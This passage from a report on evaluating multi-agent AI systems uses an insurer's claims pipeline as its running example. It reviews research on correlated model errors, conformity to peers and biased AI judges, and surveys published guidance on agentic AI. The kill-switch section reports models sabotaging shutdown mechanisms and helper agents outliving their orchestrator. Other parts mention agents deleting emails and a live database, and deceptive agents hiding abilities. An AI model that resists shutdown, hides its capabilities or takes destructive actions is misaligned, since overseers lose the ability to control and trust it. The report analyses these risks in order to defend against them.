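Here *N* is the number of estimates and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.591 among small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than across them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.2, three human forecasts would be worth about 2.1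 independent ones.

### How often agents abandon a right answer

The conformity experiments adapt a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in 1951 had people make an easy visual judgement after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. In the language-model version, the other participants' answers are scripted text.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested four families of small open models. They took the factual questions that each model answered correctly alone and asked them again after up to nine scripted participants had given the same wrong answer. Conformity rose with the size of the group. In a control with one model, Llama-3-8B, the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so it was the participants' agreement, not the conversational format, that had misled it. Llama-3-8B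 also conformed less in subject areas where it was more accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. The models conformed more on questions where they had initially been less confident.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used 3,299 reasoning questions, 11 models and six scripted peers who answered first. For the largest model in each of five series, they measured how many answers that had been right alone became wrong:

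| What the peers did | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3% |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last one, 47%, measures how often models gave up a correct answer that their peers now supported, which looks more like blanket distrust. An insurer that quoted it as the rate of giving in to a majority would be describing the opposite behavior.

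Asking an agent whether it conformed cannot replace the experiment. When Weng and colleagues asked, Llama3-70B reported that the other agents had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B reported this in 7 of 260.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models, released between 2023 and 2026, on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table shows how many correct answers the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

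| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 15% of those on MMLU and 34% on GPQA. Individual models ranged from 2% to 84% on MMLU, and size did not predict a model's rate, so an average is little help to an insurer that has already chosen a model.

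Stronger models seem to resist peer pressure better on tasks they can do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models. The six that were most reliable at its tasks conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's human subjects, but each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every frontier model conformed when the suggested answer was close to its own, but hardly at all when it was far away. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. An assessment agent that would reject $12,000 for a $1,200 repair might therefore accept $1,350, and later $1,500.

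Researchers disagree about whether peers do more harm than good. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers misled models more effectively than correct peers corrected them. In Hussain and Nielbo's results, by contrast, correct peers repaired about 60% of wrong MMLU answers, while wrong peers overturned 23% of right ones. The insurer has to measure both rates on its own claims.

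### Choosing a measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | Share of bad claims that every agent misses when working alone | It needs claims with known answers, and enough of them to catch a rare event |
| Similarity of outputs | A score for how alike the agents' texts are | Similar wording can carry opposite verdicts |
| Entropy | How evenly the agents' answers are spread | It is zero when all agree, whether they are right or wrong |
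| Abandonment rate | Right answers lost after seeing peers, divided by answers that were right alone | An agent that ignores everybody scores a perfect 0% |
| Majority needed | The fewest wrong peers that overturn, say, 20% of right answers | It depends on how plausible the wrong answer is |

The joint error rate is the most useful measure for monoculture because it measures the failure directly. Output similarity is easier to measure, since a program can compare texts without knowing the right answer, but it can mislead in either direction. "The invoice appears genuine" and "The invoice does not appear genuine" differ by only a few words but lead to opposite decisions. "No sign of forgery, approve" and "Paperwork fits a real repair, recommend settlement" share almost no words, but if the invoice is forged, they are the same mistake. Comparing verdicts avoids the wording problem, though two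 agents can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

Entropy has a simple formula:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of agents that give answer *i*. If two of three reviewers approve a claim and one objects, the entropy is 0.92 bits. If all three approve, it is 0 whether or not the claim is honest, so a low average may only mean that most claims are easy. An agent that answers at random would raise the entropy without adding information.

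Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest that these measures are better used to compare how reviewers judge familiar and new kinds of fraud. If the reviewers sometimes disagree about familiar forgeries but unanimously approve a new kind, they probably share a blind spot.

### What the remedies achieve

The evidence for using different models, the obvious remedy for monoculture, is modest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. The diverse groups repeated one another's wrong answers slightly less often, by 0.014 on a scale corrected for chance, and the margin of error included zero.

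A majority vote that mixes strong and weak models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Chen tested every trio from a set of 15 models and found that on harder questions the vote averaged 10 points below the trio's best member. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On a benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

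Diversity also costs money, because each model needs its own prompts, tests and retests after updates. And reviewers who make different mistakes will object to different honest claims, so more of those claims are held. Suppose each of the three reviewers objects to 4% of honest claims. If they all object to the same ones, the insurer holds 4%, but if their objections are independent, it holds 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. With 100 bad claims among 10,000, moving from the common blind spot to full independence would stop about five more bad claims and hold about 745 more honest ones.

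So there is a reasonable case for using one well-tested model, especially if the second model would be weaker. But a forger who finds that model's blind spot can exploit it on every claim. A check that does not rely on a language model, such as calling the repair shop about large invoices, may be a better second opinion than another model.

**Blind first answers.** If every agent records a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts, conformity cannot affect those first verdicts. The method takes few resources and gives the insurer the data for the test described earlier, but it does not reduce monoculture. It is consistent with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's finding that a vote over separate runs beat a debate. If agents do go on to discuss a claim, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends that they check a peer's answer against the input rather than count it as a vote. The paper also found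 that a label of authority made models follow an endorsed answer whether or not it was right, so calling the fraud agent "senior investigator" is probably unwise.

Reid and colleagues recommend varying which agent speaks first so that the same one doesn't always set the direction. None of these experiments measured how much that helps, but varying the order is also a good test for false agreement. If the group usually adopts the first speaker's view, whichever agent that is, the discussion is adding little.

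**An assigned dissenter.** Zhu and colleagues added one participant who gave a different wrong answer, and found that this reduced conformity in the more susceptible models. When Hussain and Nielbo tried this on their larger set, the dissenter preserved only 1.5 points of right answers on MMLU, with a margin of error that included zero. A dissenter with the correct answer preserved 7.5 points. The benefit seems to come from the content of the objection, and an agent instructed to object to everything will be right only by accident. Giving one agent different evidence, such as the original photographs, would be more useful.

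Prompts that ask agents to reconsider or think independently also make them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers, an effect most tests miss. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments on MMLU, models prompted to reflect abandoned right answers 7.9 points less often when their peers were wrong, but they also accepted corrections 15.3 points less often when their peers were right. Such a prompt helps overall only if right agents face wrong peers about twice as often as wrong agents face right ones. The insurer can calculate this ratio from the answers its agents give before seeing those of their peers.

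Only one method, reasoning step by step before answering, improved both rates. On subjects where a model could work out the answer, such as mathematics, it raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither rate much. An agent can add up the lines of an invoice, but it cannot deduce whether a repair shop exists. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a lookup would help in such cases, though they did not test it.

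### When the judge shares the blind spot

An AI judge that runs on the same model as the agents shares their blind spot. Suppose an insurer's agents miss 100 of 1,000 forgeries, and the judge would also miss 10% of the 1,000. If their errors are independent, the judge finds 90 of the 100 missed forgeries, and the insurer estimates that its agents miss 9%. If half of each one's misses come from a common blind spot, the judge finds only about 47, and the estimate falls to 4.7%, less than half the true rate of 10%.

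Kim and colleagues found this effect on the leaderboards by using some models' answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own provider. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which could lead an insurer to reject an upgrade.

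*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical AI judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Revealing the models' identities made little difference, so hiding who wrote an answer is not enough to prevent this preference. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the preference either.

Some of this apparent favouritism may simply reflect hard questions, since a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a similar model. The insurer can do the same with 100 wrong decisions from its own agents and 100 comparable ones from agents on another model. If the judge passes 30 of the first set and 12 of the second, the shared model is a likely reason for the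 difference. If it passes 30 of each, the judge is weak on such cases, and changing supplier may not help.

Checking the judge against a second one brings back the problem of false agreement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judge therefore still has to be calibrated against people, on a sample that includes failures that both the agents and the judge would miss. A random sample would rarely contain any, so fraud investigators should create new forgeries without using the model that will judge them.

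## What current practice cannot yet do

There is no standard test for multi-agent systems. Suppose the insurer has mapped its agents, listed their possible failures, tested them in stages and calibrated its judges against people, as described so far. If an auditor asks whether the claims system has passed a standard test, the insurer can only hand over its own records. Reid and colleagues (2026) list the lack of such a test among several open problems that an organisation cannot solve just by being more careful.

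### No agreed test for a whole system

A standard test is harder to write for a system that changes, as multi-agent systems do. The insurer starts extra copies of the intake agent on busy days, and a new shared folder can connect two previously separate agents, so a carefully drawn system boundary may be out of date a month later. The agents also adapt to their surroundings and to each other. A fraud agent that remembers earlier claims may judge an invoice differently after 10,000 claims than on its first day, so two testers who examine the same system at different times could get different results that are both correct.

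The number of situations to test also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each agent can be in one of five conditions: complete information, incomplete information, wrong information, a slow tool or an overfull memory. Four agents then have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Because results vary, the insurer runs each combination 30 times, which takes 18,750 runs. A fifth agent raises this to 93,750 and a sixth to 468,750.

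Software testers reduce the number of combinations they must run by choosing a set in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. For up to six agents with five conditions each, 25 combinations are enough, or 750 runs at 30 runs per combination. But for any three agents, these cover only a fifth of the possible combinations of conditions. They also don't account for the order of events, which was crucial to the AI Village's imaginary contact list.

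Reid and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks are simplified, which leaves a wide gap between the tests and real use. They call for new standards but do not draft one. A common benchmark would let a buyer compare two systems, but it is hard to think of tasks that would suit both an insurer's payment chain and a swarm of research agents, and developers would soon tune their agents to it. A standard procedure seems more practical. It could require every tester to report the agents' versions, the length and number of runs, the faults inserted and the scoring method. The results would be easier to check but still hard to compare, since one system might have faced much easier cases.

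### What the published guidance recommends

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which matches AI risks to existing frameworks for use in audits, found that few frameworks cover agentic AI in any depth. Those that do all date from 2025 or 2026.

The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile comes closest to a test plan. Madkour, Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote it to extend the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they recommend comparing a multi-agent system with individual agents that each do part of the same task, with people where possible, and with its own past results. These baselines resemble those in the 2025 Gradient report. They also recommend that testers simulate partial failures, shortages and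 deadlines, and that red teams focus on interactions instead of testing agents in isolation.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), puts more weight on limiting agents. It has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, and its advice begins with choosing suitable uses and restricting what an agent may do. IMDA was still working on guidelines for testing agentic applications when it released the framework in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

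Two other documents approach the subject from cybersecurity. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers failures that cascade from agent to agent. It recommends limiting the damage one failure can do, in both testing and use, and automatically checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the "Five Eyes" security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists "structural risks" as one of its five groups of risks. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the agencies recommend red teaming, simulated environments and ways to undo an agent's actions. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they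 also want organisations to deploy agents progressively and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

NIST's own work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards in February. It treats threats in multi-agent systems as a separate area of risk, but in July it was still preparing further reports on security controls.

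| Guidance | Most useful for | What the insurer might take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile | Designing tests | Compare the four agents' combined result with each agent's result on its own part |
| Singapore's framework | Deciding what agents may do | Ask whether an agent needs to send payments at all |
| OWASP list | Limiting damage | Stop all payments once an hour's total passes $50,000 |
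| Five Eyes guidance | Securing a gradual rollout | Rehearse recalling a batch of payments before the pilot starts |
| NIST's agent work | Planning ahead | Keep records that would fit a later security standard |

These bodies agree more about what could go wrong than about how to measure it. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that many measurement techniques are underdeveloped, especially for behaviour that emerges from interactions. The Five Eyes agencies call for evaluations designed specifically for agents.

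### The dispute over checkpoints and kill switches

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a post by a single author, calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but argues that its controls treat agents too much like single models.

Madkour and colleagues suggest that a person should step in after, for example, a certain number of tool calls or a certain time without supervision. A critic objects that the important decisions may already have happened by then. If the review comes after 50 tool calls and a payment agent sends the money on the 30th, the reviewer is too late to stop the payment.

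The critic also argues that a kill switch is not enough. An agent may work around it, and the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Even a working switch may stop only one agent and leave the helpers it started running. The critic sees a similar weakness in permissions, which stay fixed while an agent's scope changes as it works. The post recommends approval before sensitive actions, a filter on every action and several layers of shutdown, all from the critic's own catalogue of 48 controls, which the post also promotes.

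A good reply to the point about checkpoints is that the profile, as PPC Land describes it, also calls for checking plans before agents carry them out and for human approval of external communications. The critic's claim that agents do not work in discrete steps is too strong, because each tool call passes through the agent's harness, which can hold a payment until somebody approves it. The critic's own approval gate depends on this. The profile also provides for partial shutdowns that withdraw particular permissions, so its controls are less static than the post suggests.

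The problem of helper agents that keep running after their orchestrator stops is harder to solve. Reid and colleagues describe this failure and suggest that an orchestrator should pass a shutdown signal to every agent it has started. They also suggest a cap on how many helpers can run at once and a time limit for each, which works even if the signal never arrives. An insurer can test these controls in a sandbox by stopping an orchestrator mid-job, waiting a minute and counting the agents still running. The insurer should keep the controls outside the agents' reach, but a test with cooperative agents would still provide little evidence about whether the controls would stop an agent that resists shutdown.

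### Approving an agent that has no list of tasks

The four agents in the claims system have narrow jobs, so a risk assessor can go through what each one does. Suppose the insurer now wants a general assistant that can use email, the claim file and the payment service to do whatever claims staff ask. Conventional risk assessment starts from a full list of activities, and nobody can write one for this assistant. Reid and colleagues say that many such systems never get beyond experiments because assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise.

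The usual solution is to restrict the agent until a list becomes possible. For example, the assistant might be allowed to read claims and draft letters but not to send anything or pay anyone. This is often the right decision, and a restricted assistant can still save a lot of work. But the restriction removes most of the reason for having a general assistant. Reid and colleagues therefore raise two other possibilities, without claiming that either is ready to use.

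An organisation could approve each plan an agent proposes, instead of approving the agent once. Judging a plan is much easier than predicting what the agent might do in any situation. For example, after a hailstorm, an insurer's staff might ask the agent to clear 3,000 claims. The agent proposes to sort them by postcode, ask for missing photographs, and pay every claim below $1,000 without waiting for the photographs. The reviewer crosses out the last step.

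Agents are useful partly because they change their plans when a step fails. But if every change needs approval, 40 revised plans a day at ten minutes each would take a reviewer almost seven hours. If agents can make changes without approval, they may do something quite different from what the reviewer approved. Plans that are reasonable on their own can also cause problems together. For example, one plan might raise the limit for automatic payments during the storm, and another might drop the request for photographs to save time. Together they would let larger claims through with very little evidence.

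An agent's written plan, like its stated reasoning, may not match its actions. Reid and colleagues describe a technique for protecting private data that could help. A planning agent writes a script, and a separate program runs it while blocking data from going anywhere it shouldn't. The reviewer could then approve the actual instructions. Because a fixed script can't adapt to unexpected cases, this suits a routine batch of claims better than an unusual one.

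The organisation could instead expand the agent's permissions gradually as it builds a record. The agent might start with drafts that staff check, move on to payments below $100, and later get a higher limit. This continues the approach of a pilot in normal use, with permissions that the insurer can also take away. People seem to do something like this already. In Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often.

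Reid and colleagues raise an objection to their own comparison of AI agents with apprentices, which is that an AI system cannot be sanctioned or held answerable. An apprentice who approves a false claim may have to explain it to a manager and could lose the job, which is a reason to be careful and to ask when unsure, but the threat of dismissal has no such effect on an agent.

The insurer can deal with part of this by making a named person answerable for the assistant, as Reid and colleagues recommend for every agent. A claimant then knows who has to explain a decision and correct it. But the named person may not realistically have been able to foresee that decision. The arrangement is fair only if this person can also restrict the assistant or switch it off.

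An apprentice's record is also better evidence about future work than the assistant's, because a supplier can replace the assistant's model overnight. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another. If 20 claims adjusters share the 3,000 hailstorm claims equally and one misreads the policy's hail clause, about 150 claims go wrong. If 20 copies of the assistant all misread it, all 3,000 could. A good record from ordinary weeks would not rule this out, so the insurer should also limit how many claims the copies can decide in total before a person checks a sample.

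### Failures that stay private

The insurer could choose better limits if it knew how other companies' agents had failed. Reid and colleagues name three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Dramatic incidents are more likely to appear in these collections. The report's examples include an agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta and a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database. If one agent misreads another's message and a clerk notices the next day, the public will probably never hear of it, although other insurers could learn more from that case than from the dramatic ones.

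A single organisation learns slowly about rare failures. At 2,000 claims a week, the insurer would see about two cases a year of a failure that affects one claim in 50,000. Ten similar insurers that shared their records would together see about 20 cases a year, enough to start looking for a common cause.

Madkour and colleagues want organisations to report incidents to public databases. Reid and colleagues also suggest that organisations whose agents share an environment agree to report incidents to one another. Companies may be more candid with a small group than with the public, but they still have reasons not to report incidents. A report can damage a company's reputation or expose claimants' private details, and a precise account of how a forged invoice got past four agents would help forgers.

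Failure reports are also hard to interpret. If one insurer reports 12 failures and another reports 2, the second may have better agents, fewer claims or less thorough checks. A useful report would therefore give the number of claims, the share that were checked, how the failure was found and what caused it. Even then, the companies that look hardest for failures will appear to have the most. Requiring every participant to report would reduce this disadvantage for honest companies, as long as somebody also checked that participants were looking for failures.

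### Testing agents that belong to somebody else

The insurer can put its own agents in a sandbox together, but it needs the repair shop's agreement to include the shop's agent. Reid and colleagues use three tiers, defined by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | It knows where each agent came from | The insurer's four agents |
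| Federated governance | Their organisations accept the same rules and use shared infrastructure | The rules bind every participant | Approved repair shops connect their invoicing agents under a contract |
| Open environment | No central authority | Whatever an agent can verify, which may be nothing | An unknown claimant's assistant files a claim on the public website |

The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. The insurer can also enter the third tier without noticing if claimants start using agents to fill in a form designed for people. A separate entrance for agents would help only with those that identify themselves.

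In the federated tier, each organisation's agents can pass that organisation's tests and still fail when they work with other organisations' agents. Suppose a repair shop's agent marks an invoice "authorised" because the car's owner agreed to the work. The insurer's agent takes the word to mean that the insurer has approved the price, so it skips a check. Each agent followed its own company's definition, so neither company would find the problem on its own.

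Reid and colleagues propose joint evaluation, in which the participating organisations test their agents together in a shared sandbox and share the results. The contract between them could make this compulsory. Joint evaluation would probably catch the confusion over "authorised" quickly, but it would be difficult for the participants. The repair shop may not want to reveal how its agent negotiates, the insurer has good reason to hide its fraud checks, and suppliers may build agents to incompatible standards. The results would also need frequent updating. If 30 organisations each update their agent once a month, retesting each new version with the other 29 agents means testing 870 pairings a month.

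Without a shared sandbox, the insurer can build imitations of the other agents. The easiest imitation is another copy of its own agent, but a copy would interpret "authorised" in the same way, so the test would pass. Varying the model, the meanings of important words and the goals makes a better test. An imitation repair agent told to maximise revenue might find that a $4,990 invoice avoids the human check at $5,000. The value of these tests still depends on how accurately the insurer guesses what the real agents are like.

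Some failures appear only across a whole market, not between any two organisations. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as insurance, in which many consumers have agents that look for the best price. When one company cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The company then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next company, even though each is doing what its user wants. A compulsory delay before each switch could dampen the swings, and a market-wide monitor could pause switching altogether, but no single insurer can impose either.

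Joint evaluation is not possible when the other party is unknown. It is worth having the insurer's testers play a hostile claimant's agent and try to defeat the system, but this cannot establish what a real stranger's agent can do. An agent may hide an ability through any number of friendly conversations, even though a single example would be enough to prove the ability exists. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

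They describe two ways to operate in this tier. The insurer can tightly limit what its public-facing agents can do, which is the obvious choice for claims, or it can deploy more capable agents that deal only with others following the same voluntary standards. The second option needs a reliable way to tell who is behind an agent, and no widely trusted body yet issues identities that show this. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, so a recommendation from a hundred agents there might reflect one person's opinion.

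Tests in this tier also go out of date. In one of the report's examples, a booking agent passes its tests with only a handful of rivals, but six months later competes with dozens for the same few places. Reid and colleagues suggest updating simulations regularly and comparing the agent with its own earlier behaviour. The comparison can show that the agent has changed, but not whether other agents have learned to exploit behaviour that stayed the same.

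### Whether the method reduces failures

Much of the evidence for the method concerns its parts, such as the safety lead in the sepsis experiment and the use of STPA at Google. Neither study measured what happens when an organisation adopts the whole method, from the first list of failures to monitoring after release. Even if the parts work well, they may add little if managers ignore the findings or if the work distracts from simpler repairs.

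Counting failures before and after an organisation adopts the method could easily give the wrong answer about whether it works, because staff may also start noticing a larger share of failures. Suppose the insurer's agents cause 100 wrong payments a year and staff notice 30. After the insurer adopts the method, the agents cause 60 and staff notice 48. Recorded failures have risen by 60% even though actual failures have fallen by 40%. A fair comparison would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of claims from each period with the same effort.

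Comparing organisations that use a risk analysis method with those that don't would take a large study. Suppose similar insurers average two serious failures each a year and the method halves this. If the failures occur independently, a one-year trial would need about 24 insurers with the method and 24 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the insurers differed much in the claims they handle or the models they use.

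An easier test is to check the method's predictions. Before release, the insurer could rank its expected failure modes, estimate how often each will occur, and give the list to someone outside the project. After a year, that person could check how many of the actual failures were near the top and how far off the estimates were. The ranking matters because a list of 200 possibilities will include almost anything that happens. For comparison, another analyst could write a list in one afternoon without using the method. If the quick list predicts the year's failures equally well, the longer analysis has not improved the insurer's predictions, though it may still have led to repairs that prevented other failures.

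A large insurer could go further by introducing the method one department at a time, in random order, while the same reviewers sample claims from every department. Comparing departments that have the method with those still waiting for it would help separate its effect from that of a new model that all departments receive at once.
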